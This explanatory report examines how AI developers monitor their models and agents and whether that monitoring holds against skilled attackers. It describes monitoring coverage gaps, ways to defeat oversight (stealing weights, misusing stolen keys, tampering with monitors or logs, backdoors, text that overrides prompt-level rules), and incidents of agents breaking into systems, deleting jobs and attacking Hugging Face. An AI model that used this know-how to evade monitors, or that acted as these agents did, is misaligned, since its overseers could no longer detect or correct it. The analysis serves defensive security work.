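# Can AI developers monitor their systems against a determined, skilled attacker?

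## How developers monitor the AI systems they run

Monitoring an AI model means collecting and examining evidence of what people ask it, what it produces and what it does, so that someone can act on that evidence. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, do this to stop customers from using a model for crimes, such as writing malicious software, and to notice when a model working with some independence does something nobody asked for. Oversight combines monitoring with the power to intervene, for example by blocking a request, closing an account or stopping a model. It relies on passwords, human staff and software with flaws, as in any other company, so someone skilled at breaking into computers can attack the oversight as well as the model.

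### Weights, inference and agents

A language model is stored as a set of files containing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of these files and enough computing power can run the model. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. Developers of closed models keep the weights on servers they own or rent and sell only the outputs. Customers get these through a chat website or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to the developer's servers and receive text back. Some developers instead publish their weights, so other people can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor it.

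An AI agent is a model connected to tools. Software around the model, called a scaffold, gives it a task, and the model responds with a tool call, which is text that the scaffold carries out as a command, a web search or a change to a file. The scaffold returns the result, the model produces the next call, and the loop can run for hours. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is a set of working notes in ordinary language, before they answer or act. Agents are harder to monitor than chat models in one respect, because a chat answer does nothing until a person uses it, while a tool call may have deleted a file before anyone reads the record. Developers can prevent this by checking the call before the scaffold carries it out.

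### The path of a request

When a firm's software sends a question to a model over the API, it includes an API key, a long secret string that works like a password. The developer's server checks that the key is valid, looks up the account it belongs to and the models that account may use, and records the time and origin of the request. This confirms that the sender has the key but doesn't identify the sender.

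Developers also use automated classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into permitted and prohibited. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), classifiers on its generally released models check inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited uses such as malware development. Much of the detection for uploaded images relies on an older technique, hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known illegal images. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child-abuse material. Hash matching accounted for 12,614 of them, and a classifier for images not on any list accounted for 2,018. These counts don't show how much the tools missed.

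The answer then goes back to the customer, and the developer stores the exchange for as long as the contract allows. Stored exchanges make account-level analysis possible, in which the developer looks for patterns across many requests from one customer. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary on the company's document of that name, gives two reasons for this. A hacking campaign can consist of requests that look harmless one by one, and a thief with a stolen key can use a customer's own account to attack that customer. Anthropic had caught several attacks of the second kind only by looking across many requests over time. Some customers have contracts under which the developer keeps nothing, so it can't do this analysis for them.

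Human reviewers examine what the automated layers flag. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) uses internal labels to track groups that abuse its models, with cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The usual sanction is a ban. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans and granted 1,700, roughly 3%. This low rate is only weak evidence that the bans were right, because it excludes everyone who did not appeal and Anthropic itself decides the appeals. Anthropic also takes reports of safety problems from outsiders through a public disclosure form and pays for others through private bug-bounty programmes.

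Developers also monitor the servers themselves through logs. Operating systems and network equipment record which employee logged in, which program started and how much data left the building. Anthropic expanded this monitoring in 2026 and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Server logs contain little about what a customer asked, but they are where developers would look for someone copying the weights, since copying produces no prompt or answer for a classifier to examine.

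### Watching people and watching agents

Developers use the layers on that path mostly to monitor people. They also monitor what the AI agent does, and can use the same transcript for both purposes. A reviewer checking on a person wants to know what the account holder is trying to achieve and whether the rules permit it. When the reviewer is checking on an agent, the user may be entirely honest, and the question is whether the agent did something the user would not have wanted. A developer responds to a customer's misuse by banning the customer, but if an agent misbehaves, the developer stops it, undoes what it did and perhaps changes its training.

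Agents that work inside the company often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the weights, and staff may run versions without the safety filters that customers get. Developers also use their newest models internally for weeks or months before any release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it, and that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it. Some models may never be released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic does not plan to release.

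Delaney and colleagues divide the danger into misbehaviour by the AI and misuse by insiders, people with legitimate access who may act willingly or under pressure. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, but it sets no minimum standard for the safeguards.

### An internal pipeline in detail

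The fullest public description of internal monitoring comes from Anthropic, in its April 2026 update on the alignment risk of Claude Mythos Preview. The pipeline works offline, that is, on records of actions the agent has already taken. Two automated monitors begin it, both running on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. One receives only the agent's output, including its chain of thought. The other also receives the prompt, meaning everything the agent had in front of it. They cover most internal users, at very different rates:

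| Monitor | Internal traffic | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | Outputs with a chain of thought, from the most common scaffolds | All |
| Output only | Other outputs with a chain of thought and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Prompt and output | Exchanges with action tool calls, from the most common scaffolds | 25% |
| Prompt and output | Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
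| Prompt and output | All traffic | 0.02% |
| Prompt and output | Whatever the output-only monitor flags | All |

Agents act many times in one session, so a monitor that samples 25% of actions will examine at least one action in most sessions. If it picks each action independently, it will do so in about 94% of sessions that contain ten actions. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the figure is about 2%. Coverage therefore depends heavily on which software an employee uses to run the agent.

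The monitors flag around 1% of ordinary internal traffic, far too much for people to read. A second stage removes common false alarms, discarding 95% of what the prompt-and-output monitor flagged, and summarizes the rest. Researchers then read about 50 trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent's actions) a week and escalate any that worry them. Staff report an incident on the company's internal chat, decide how much effort to spend on it, and may reverse the agent's actions or patch the gap. Anthropic has not evaluated how well these follow-up investigations work.

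Whether 50 trajectories a week is enough depends on what the second stage filters out, and there is little evidence about that. Anthropic mixed five transcripts of harmful conduct from an internal exercise into a day's traffic and found that four reached the top. With only five trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 28% to 99%. In ordinary use, Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The first stage flagged both incidents but the second surfaced neither, which Anthropic thinks is probably because the second stage's filters favour the most serious kinds of risk. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, criticises Anthropic for publishing how often its monitors flag staged attacks but not how often those attacks survive the later filters and reach a person. The five-transcript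 test comes closest to providing that figure, but it covers only one of the two monitors.

Other gaps come from activity outside the pipeline. In April it did not cover reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or most evaluations, though Anthropic logged all of the reinforcement learning and most of the evaluations. Problems in logged activity can go unnoticed until someone reviews the logs. Claude models broke into real computer systems during outside cybersecurity tests, with the earliest case in April 2026. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, Anthropic said that about three months passed before anyone noticed. The company began reviewing the transcripts in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In another case, described in the commentary on the August risk report, an employee's agent ran without logging and started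 other agents, one of which deleted many jobs on a sensitive cluster. Staff learned of the incident from the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

By the end of August Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents on its frontier models. For its own high-risk evaluations it added a real-time classifier that recognises an attempt to escape the test environment, blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Real-time checks are useful because offline review is delayed. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) pieced together a typical developer's safeguards from public documents. Among companies that gave a figure, they found a lag of about 30 minutes between an agent's action and human review, enough time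 for an agent to issue many commands. Slower review is still needed because it can take in a whole session, while blocking works only on conduct that a classifier can recognise from the action at hand.

Comparison with other companies is difficult. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, published by Tech Policy Press, Carlucci and colleagues cite an OpenAI report of roughly 1,000 escalations of moderate severity over five months and note that Google DeepMind has published a roadmap for monitoring its internal agents. GovAI knew of no company besides Anthropic and OpenAI that had published information on its offline monitoring. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI privately gave the evaluation organisation METR non-public information on how they use and monitor AI internally for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

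### What an attack can damage

Security engineers divide what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these categories to AI systems. Confidentiality means that the weights, the training data and what users type and receive stay secret. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the weights, the data or the systems used for training and inference. Availability means that the system runs when people need it. Banerjee and Aarne think that market incentives protect availability, since outages cost revenue, and that companies and governments neglect integrity.

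The monitor needs the same three protections, but the argument about the market does not apply to it, because customers complain within minutes when a model goes down and don't notice when a monitor does. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors while the classifiers that block help with biological weapons were off. A setting, not an attacker, had switched off both the classifiers and the logging of their flags, so the failure left no trace where staff would have looked for one. Only because Anthropic had kept transcripts could it later run another classifier over them, which found no sign of worrying misuse.

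Confidentiality covers the customer conversations a monitor collects and the details of how it works. Anthropic removed the description of its pipeline's known weak points from the public version of the April document. It concedes that its defences depend to a significant extent on obscurity, and that they would be somewhat weaker against a model in which a competent person had planted the relevant information. Integrity covers the monitor's code, settings and logs. Anthropic writes that stored training records allow an investigation after the fact, but only "absent tampering".

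### Four ways to defeat oversight

An intruder can steal a model through exfiltration, which means copying data out of the systems where it is meant to stay. Once the weights are on someone else's computers, the developer's monitor receives no data from the stolen copy, even if the monitor is working perfectly. Delaney and colleagues distinguish exfiltration from sabotage and internal misuse because the thief can train the safety measures out of the copy and use it without any of the developer's safeguards.

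An attacker may find it easier to use the model under a false identity, with a stolen key or an invented customer, than to steal it. This doesn't require breaking into the developer's servers. Classifiers still examine the content, but the account history isn't the attacker's own, and a ban applies to the key's owner or the invented customer.

A more ambitious intruder alters the monitor or its records, so that staff see either no alarms or a false history. To staff, this would look roughly like the classifier outage, with no alarm and no log of the alarms that should have sounded.

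The attacker's remaining option is to alter the model. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. One form of subversion is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions its maker chose. Monitoring may still catch the resulting behaviour if the monitor works properly. But Anthropic's monitors are also language models, so an attacker who can alter models may be able to alter both the monitor and the model it watches.

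In each of these cases, the attacker may be a person or an AI agent. Anthropic now counts among its risks that its own models could break out of its systems and that attackers could use AI models, its own or others', to break in. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. An agent working inside a developer's systems already has access that an outsider would first have to gain. In the typical company that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed, coding agents can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards and have the technical means to try to change those safeguards.

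## What monitoring must do to count as effective

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that one of them might write a program to take over the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel of specialists, concluded that no commercial system of the day could withstand such a user. The usual defences kept outsiders away from the building and the communication lines, but this attacker already had an account. A customer of an AI company also has an account, and an AI agent working inside the company has similar access. Security researchers still use the standard that came out of the Air Force study.

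### The reference monitor

The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list specifies which actions, such as reading or deleting, each user or program may perform on each file or device. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, it must check every access, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

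If an attacker can alter the monitoring mechanism, its verdicts can't be trusted. Any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security system and has to meet the same standard. The mechanism must also be small enough to examine, because otherwise nobody can know whether its checks are correct or whether anything bypasses them.

Anderson applied these conditions to a Honeywell computer. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs had to call on the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system did not qualify as a reference monitor itself, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to examine completely, and test teams had broken into it more than once. Anderson thought such tests could show that a system was weak but were poor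 proof that it was secure, since a better team might succeed where another had failed.

The concept also assumes several things, including working hardware, physical security and reliable identification of every user. A stolen API key defeats identification, because the mechanism then applies the key owner's rules to the thief.

Anderson wanted to be able to certify that a malicious user could not get past a system's controls. A monitor that meets none of the three conditions can still catch many attackers, but its developers can't certify that none will get past it.

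### How an AI service measures up

Coverage failures are the easiest to find. In the outage at Anthropic that The Next Web reported, the classifiers may have been accurate, but the contractors' traffic never reached them. Developers who monitor only a sample of traffic leave gaps deliberately, and resale creates others. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to Anthropic's Claude models. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to two of the newest, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days and checks it for abuse offline. Some eligible business customers are exempt until the end of 2026. AWS staff may review what the classifiers flag, but the company does not pass the stored prompts and answers to Anthropic. If a group of attackers divides its work between AWS and Anthropic's own API, neither company has a full record of what the group did.

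For agents, coverage depends on where the check sits. Some developers write a rule into the prompt, for example that the agent must not send data outside the company. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares AI agents with operating systems, argues that such a rule can't work as a reference monitor because it reaches the model in the same input as the web pages and files the agent reads. Text in those pages and files can override the rule, however carefully it is worded. The paper concludes that the check must sit outside the model and cover every path to an effect. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor placed where the host computer exchanges data with the outside, so that it runs on every event in both directions.

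Moving the check outside the model protects the check's code, but a monitor that is a language model still has to read text written by the customer or the agent. Anderson's mechanism compared each request with a list that the request couldn't change. With a language-model monitor, an attacker who can't touch the software can still try to influence the verdict through the text. Monitors that read a model's chain of thought have a related problem, because the model being monitored writes the evidence. OpenAI uses this method on its internal agents and says it works only while the reasoning stays informative and legible, so the company tries not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning.

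The condition on size is the hardest to meet. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a checker that comes close. The checker sits between a model and its tools and checks each tool call against four layers of fixed rules. Any layer can refuse the call, and engineers can analyse and test each layer separately. The checker runs in its own process, where the agent can't change the rules. *Causality Laundering* claims that the checker has all three of Anderson's properties, assuming the agent has no other route to its tools. *Kairos* assumes that its monitor is small and tamper-proof, but does not show it.

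A checker of this kind can decide whether an agent may write to a certain folder, but not whether the program a customer has asked for is malware or a classroom exercise, because that depends on meaning and purpose. Developers give such questions to large models, which nobody can fully verify, and test the models on samples of known attacks. Anderson's objection to test teams applies here too, because a classifier that has stopped every attack in a test set may fail on one that the testers did not think of.

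A developer can combine the two by having a small mechanism hold every action until a large model has judged it. *Kairos* gives a reason for holding actions back. A monitor that can only allow or refuse an action has to decide when the agent proposes it, often before it is clear where the data came from or what the agent intends. It will then either block honest work or let attacks through. If the monitor holds the action in a staging area, it can decide later with more evidence. This guarantees that the model judges each action before it takes effect, but not that the judgment is correct, and it suits only actions that can wait.

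### Detection has to be fast enough

The reference monitor acts before access takes place, but much of the monitoring at AI companies happens afterwards. For that monitoring to be effective, the company must also be able to detect and respond to an attack before the attacker gets past its protections. The security writer Winn Schwartau expresses this condition as P > D + R, where P is how long a protection delays the attacker, D is the time to detect the attack and R is the time to respond. In his example, a jewellery shop's window offers no protection, so P is zero. The alarm and the police together take 121 seconds, which gives the robbers that long to work. An early account in Times Higher Education calls this interval exposure time.

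In Schwartau's formula, P runs from the start of the attack, so it has to cover both detection and response. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on physical security, counts only the delay from walls, doors and distances beyond the first point where a sensor or guard detects the intruder. That delay should match the time the guards need to arrive. A wall that someone climbs unnoticed therefore adds nothing to the total. Likewise, a login check that an intruder passed a month before the first alarm gives an AI company no extra time to respond.

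For AI services, the time available to stop an attack (P) depends on the kind of harm. Once a customer has received dangerous instructions, nobody can take them back, so only a check before delivery helps. An agent can delete files within seconds, while some developers report a half-hour lag for human review. The time needed to copy a model's weights depends on the file size and connection speed, and a limit on outbound traffic lengthens it. If a fraud runs for two months, a reviewer who reads the previous day's records still has time to catch it. The same monitor can therefore be effective against the fraud but too slow to prevent the deletion.

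No public statistics cover how quickly AI developers detect intruders. For organisations in general, the best-known figures are for dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery. They come from the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false identities. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, malware that hides on equipment that can't run ordinary security software, lasted 393 days on average. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, they have already deleted the record of how it got in.

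Mandiant also recorded how the victims first learned of the intrusion:

| Who first noticed or told the victim | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Victims learned of the attack from someone else in 48% of cases and detected it themselves in the other 52%. Internal detection seems to be improving, since its share was 43% in 2024. The attackers who announced themselves mostly wanted a ransom, whereas someone who steals model weights to use them has no reason to contact the victim.

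These numbers come from Mandiant's own cases, which are not a random sample. Companies that remove an intruder within minutes may never call an outside investigator, which makes the figures look worse than the average. The figures also omit undiscovered intrusions, which makes them look better, and the most skilled attackers probably account for a good share of those. Mandiant attributes the rise in the median to the number of espionage and North Korean cases, so it does not necessarily mean that defenders got slower. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that technology firms were the most frequent targets, at 17% of investigations, but its statistics do not separate out AI developers. They support the modest conclusion that months of undetected access are common when the intruder wants to stay hidden.

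Response time matters as well. Often one criminal group breaks in and hands its access to another, which does the damage. Mandiant's median time for this hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A security team that used to have a working day to deal with a minor alarm may now have almost no time before the second group arrives.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

A fast alarm helps only if someone acts on it, and that depends on how often alarms are true. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out with Bayes' theorem. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of all events that are attacks. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of attacks that set off an alarm, and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that do. The probability that an alarm is true is then

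P(attack | alarm) = *d·b* / (*d·b* + *f*·(1 − *b*))

Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be true. He doubted that real detectors could reach one in 100,000 while catching at least half of the intrusions.

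AI services are much larger. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer handles a billion requests a day, 100 of them malicious. Its classifier detects 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It raises 99 true alarms and about a million false ones, so roughly one alarm in 10,000 is true. If each alarm took one minute to review, the developer would need about 2,000 full-time reviewers to check them all.

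Raising the detection rate to 100% hardly changes this, because it adds only one more true alarm among the million. For half the alarms to be true, the number of false alarms would have to fall to 99. That requires a false-positive rate of about one in ten million, which is 10,000 times lower than that of the classifier in the example. The developer can't simply tune the classifier to flag less, because it would usually miss more attacks too.

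In a later version of his article, Axelsson judged that most human operators would already have lost faith in a system even if only half its alarms were false. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides by Beznosov (2012), reproduces pages from that version. Axelsson called his input figures subjective, and the true number of malicious requests to an AI service is equally uncertain. But the conclusion holds even if the estimates are far off. If 10,000 of the billion requests were malicious instead of 100, 99% of the alarms in the example would still be false.

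Developers can do better by grouping requests by account. Suppose the billion requests come from a million accounts that send 1,000 each. An honest account then produces one false alarm on average. Investigating every account with at least one alarm would be impractical, since it would include about 63% of honest customers. But if the developer waits until an account has ten alarms, and false alarms fall at random, an honest account has about a one in nine million chance of reaching ten. The developer can then expect about 0.1 false cases among the million accounts. An attacker who sends all 100 malicious requests from one account sets off about 99 alarms, well above the threshold. About nine in ten of the accounts that reach the threshold would then belong to attackers, whereas only one alarm in 10,000 was true without grouping.

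This result assumes that false alarms fall at random and that the attacker uses only one account, and both assumptions can fail. People who do honest security work all day write requests that resemble attacks, so false alarms concentrate in their accounts. If one account in 1,000 belongs to such a person and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of their requests, about 1,000 honest accounts pass the threshold along with the attacker's. The attacker can also spread the 100 requests over 100 accounts, and then almost none of those accounts will reach ten alarms. Grouping by account therefore helps most against people who can't easily get more accounts.

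Waiting for a pattern also takes time, during which the attacker may be receiving answers. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies policies for conventional networks that set how long to wait before responding. Acting on every signal wastes effort because so many are false, while ignoring them makes the detector pointless. A longer wait improves the odds that an alarm is true but makes it harder to satisfy P > D + R.

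Grouping also requires some memory of earlier requests, and developers disagree about how to get it. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing checks for customers with zero-retention contracts assess each interaction separately. In August 2026 the company was testing a replacement that looks for patterns across related interactions without giving OpenAI access to the text. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* explains that OpenAI would receive only a narrow signal naming the type of activity and would use it to decide whether to act. Customers would investigate with their own systems and could choose to share the text. Anthropic has chosen 30-day retention instead.

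OpenAI's design protects confidential business data better, and it could make account-level detection possible where there was none. Its weakness comes from the base-rate problem. When most alarms are false, someone has to look at the evidence to separate the real ones from the false ones, and here the person best placed to do that works for the customer. That may work well if someone has stolen the customer's key, but the customer will not help if they are the attacker.

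### The sceptical argument

Everything so far has assumed a monitor that works as its owner built it. A sceptic can drop that assumption and argue as follows:

1. Every monitor rests on a trusted computing base, the hardware, software and keys that must work as intended for it to hold, and on the people who run it.
2. A skilled enough attacker can take over part of these without anyone noticing.
3. Whoever controls that part decides what the monitor receives or reports.
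4. Monitoring therefore gives no assurance against that attacker.

Every monitor depends on something that must be trusted, and Anderson accepted this for his own design. He wanted everyone who built or maintained a secure system to be cleared and highly reliable, because one programmer could plant a hidden way around the controls. Modern designs try to keep the list of trusted parts short. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for AI agents, names its trusted components and excludes the agent, its language model and its application code, so an attacker who subverts the model has not yet subverted the monitor. But the list still includes a kernel, several adapters and the cryptography, and any of these could have a flaw.

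A developer can avoid depending on a single trusted base by running several monitors on different equipment, with different staff and keys. If an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over each of two monitors unnoticed, and the chances are independent, the attacker gets both only 1% of the time. In practice, monitors usually share something, such as the login system or an administrator. If there is also a 5% chance that the attacker takes over a shared part that controls both, the total rises to about 6%, and adding more monitors that share that part can't bring it below 5%. Monitors on the same physical server can also share its hypervisor, the software that runs the server's virtual machines. Mandiant investigated attackers who took over the hypervisor and copied the virtual machines' disks without touching the operating systems where the security tools were running, which two monitors on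 the same server would both have missed.

Mandiant's cases also support the claim that skilled attackers can get in unseen. Besides the long dwell times, Kutscher reports that attackers now exploit software flaws on average about seven days before a fix exists, so even a company that installs every update at once is exposed. However, the defender needs to notice only one step of an attack to discover it. If an operation takes ten steps and each carries an independent 10% risk of discovery, the defender will discover it about 65% of the time. This advantage shrinks where the defender has blind spots, because a step on a device that keeps no logs may carry no risk of discovery. Investigators eventually found every intrusion in Mandiant's figures, but discovery could come months too late to stop a theft of weights.

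The weakest claim in the argument is that whoever controls a part controls what the monitor reports. This is true of some parts, such as a single program that all of an agent's tool calls pass through, but many others give an attacker only partial control. Someone who takes over one server can delete the logs on it, as Mandiant has seen intruders do, but not the copies already sent elsewhere. Mandiant therefore advises companies to forward logs immediately and to set an alarm for when a log unexpectedly stops. The intruder then has to keep sending believable false logs, which is harder than deleting real ones. Tamper-evident logs, which reveal later changes, and attestation, a signed statement from hardware about the code it is running, make forgery harder still. When Anthropic's classifiers were off, it still had the stored transcripts because they did not depend on the same setting.

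The absence of alarms is evidence of safety only if an attack would have made an alarm more likely. If the attacker controls everything that could raise an alarm, it is no evidence of safety, and in that sense the sceptic's conclusion is right. In the example with a billion requests, a monitor that was switched off would be correct about 99.99999% of them, because attacks are so rare. A month without alarms therefore shows very little about whether a monitor works. The developer needs other evidence, such as staged attacks that the monitor's operators do not know about in advance.

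Monitoring can still be useful against skilled attackers in general. The argument applies to an attacker who can take over all the parts that matter, unnoticed and in time, and monitoring affects how many people can do that. An attacker who must compromise two separate systems, forge records and move data slowly needs more staff and time, and may use up a zero-day (a flaw unknown to those who could repair it) that they could have used elsewhere. Some will give up or choose an easier target. These obstacles protect the weights least, because a thief needs to succeed only once. They help more against misuse through accounts, where the attacker has to keep getting past the monitor for as long as the misuse continues.

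## How attackers and defences are graded

An attacker who fails to get past a monitor may try again or look for an easier target, depending on how determined they are. Determination means how much priority they give the original target and how long they persist. Their chance of succeeding on another attempt depends on their skill, which includes expertise and resources such as staff, money and tools left over from earlier operations.

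An attacker can be skilled without being determined, or the reverse. A skilled hacker who sends the same attack to thousands of companies is not determined to break into any one of them, and will move on from a company whose security is slightly better than the others'. A banned customer with a grudge may spend a year on a single company and never get past its login page, because ordinary good security practice is enough to stop them. Neither level of security is enough against an intelligence agency that wants one particular model and has the people to go after it.

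### Five grades of attacker

A widely used scale that combines the two comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the American research organisation published in 2024. It sorts attacks into five grades of operational capacity (OC):

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
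| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or the insider's access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
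| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades |

Each grade describes an operation rather than the organisation behind it. RAND estimates that the most capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but it reserves OC5 for the handful of operations those nations care about most. Experienced hackers count as only OC1 when they attack at random, and capable groups as only OC2 when the target matters little to them. To work out which grade it faces, a developer therefore has to estimate how much an attacker wants its model, as well as who the attacker is.

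Some attackers don't fit well on a single scale. The customer with a grudge has the skill of OC1 and the patience of OC4. RAND advises readers to pick the closest grade and adjust their defences where the real threat differs. Insiders fit worst, because they may have little money or hacking ability but already have access that a syndicate would need months to gain. RAND put them in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a syndicate, though some measures differ.

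The budgets for the state grades look small because they cover only the operation. $10 million spread across a hundred people for a year is $100,000 each, which leaves nothing for tools, but a state has usually paid for its tools already. RAND therefore warns against judging a defence by the market price of an attack. If breaking into a web browser costs $500,000 on the open market, an agency that already has the means can do it again for much less.

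### Five levels of defence

Each grade of attacker has a matching security level (SL), which RAND (2024) defines by what a system can thwart. A system at SL3, for example, can likely thwart syndicates and insiders. SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system would thwart most OC5 operations.

RAND also gives each level a benchmark, which is a list of measures that a system would need at a minimum. The lists are cumulative, and most of them include some monitoring:

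| Level | Monitoring that the benchmark adds | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | A log of access to sensitive assets | None specified |
| SL2 | Logs of all sensitive interactions; tracking of copies of the weights | None specified |
| SL3 | Automated anomaly detection, human monitoring, blocking of suspicious queries, checks for altered systems | Two |
| SL4 | Hardware protection for the logs, automated alerts based on them, an enforced delay for review | Four |
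| SL5 | Nothing under that heading, but a completely isolated network for storing the weights | Eight |

A company can adopt every measure listed for a security level and still fall short of it, because the level depends on which attackers the system can stop. RAND describes the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts it consulted largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, disagreed over details at SL3, and disagreed widely above that. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) put most leading developers between SL2 and SL3, an informal estimate not based on inspections.

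### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts: 14 from leading AI companies (eight of them in security), six from national security agencies, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers used the interviews and published cases to compile 38 attack vectors (ways of getting closer to the weights) in nine categories, ranging from running unauthorised code to bribery and armed break-ins. They included a vector if they found a real case of it working, if most experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

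The experts then judged how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each vector, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each point covers 20 percentage points, so a 1 means a chance of up to 20% and a 5 means more than 80%. RAND showed the experts draft scores, collected their objections and held workshops where they could argue with each other. Three of the vectors show where the grades separate:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
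|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known flaws in software the victim has not updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting an individual zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired by the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

An attacker's grade makes little difference when the target's software is out of date. Even an amateur has about a 50% chance of success, because free and commercial toolkits can probe for known flaws automatically. A developer that updates promptly closes this route to attackers of every grade.

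For zero-days, the estimated chance of success rises most between OC2 and OC3, from 20–40% to 60–80%. One professional working for a few weeks (OC2) will probably not find a useful unknown flaw, but ten working for several months (OC3) probably will. RAND scores access to zero-days at scale as a separate vector, giving syndicates a 2 and standard state operations a 4. If a developer finds and fixes one such flaw, a syndicate may have to start again, while a state can use another from its stock.

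RAND's scores for placing an agent in a job differ between states and all other attackers, and also between a state's ordinary operations and its top priorities. The scores include the attacker's willingness to accept the cost and risk, so part of the increase from 3 to 5 may come from determination rather than skill.

In the full table, nine vectors score 1 for all of the lower three grades and higher for at least one state grade, although RAND's text counts eight. Six of the nine involve physical access or human intelligence, such as armed break-ins and pressure on the organisation. Most of the attacks that only states can carry out therefore require more than hacking, although states also have better hackers than criminals do.

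### What the scores can support

The scores are rounded expert judgements, and nobody has measured the success rates they estimate. RAND calls them a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. The researchers discarded opinions that conflicted with documented cases. The experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about the state grades, and they agreed that the AI-specific vectors were very uncertain.

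RAND thinks the scores may be too low. Many of the national security experts said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so estimates based on known cases will miss them. But many scores may be too high for a leading AI developer, because RAND assumes that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 security, unless the attack targets a specific defence. RAND also counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. A syndicate's score of 4 for zero-days therefore doesn't mean that it has a 60–80% chance of stealing a model.

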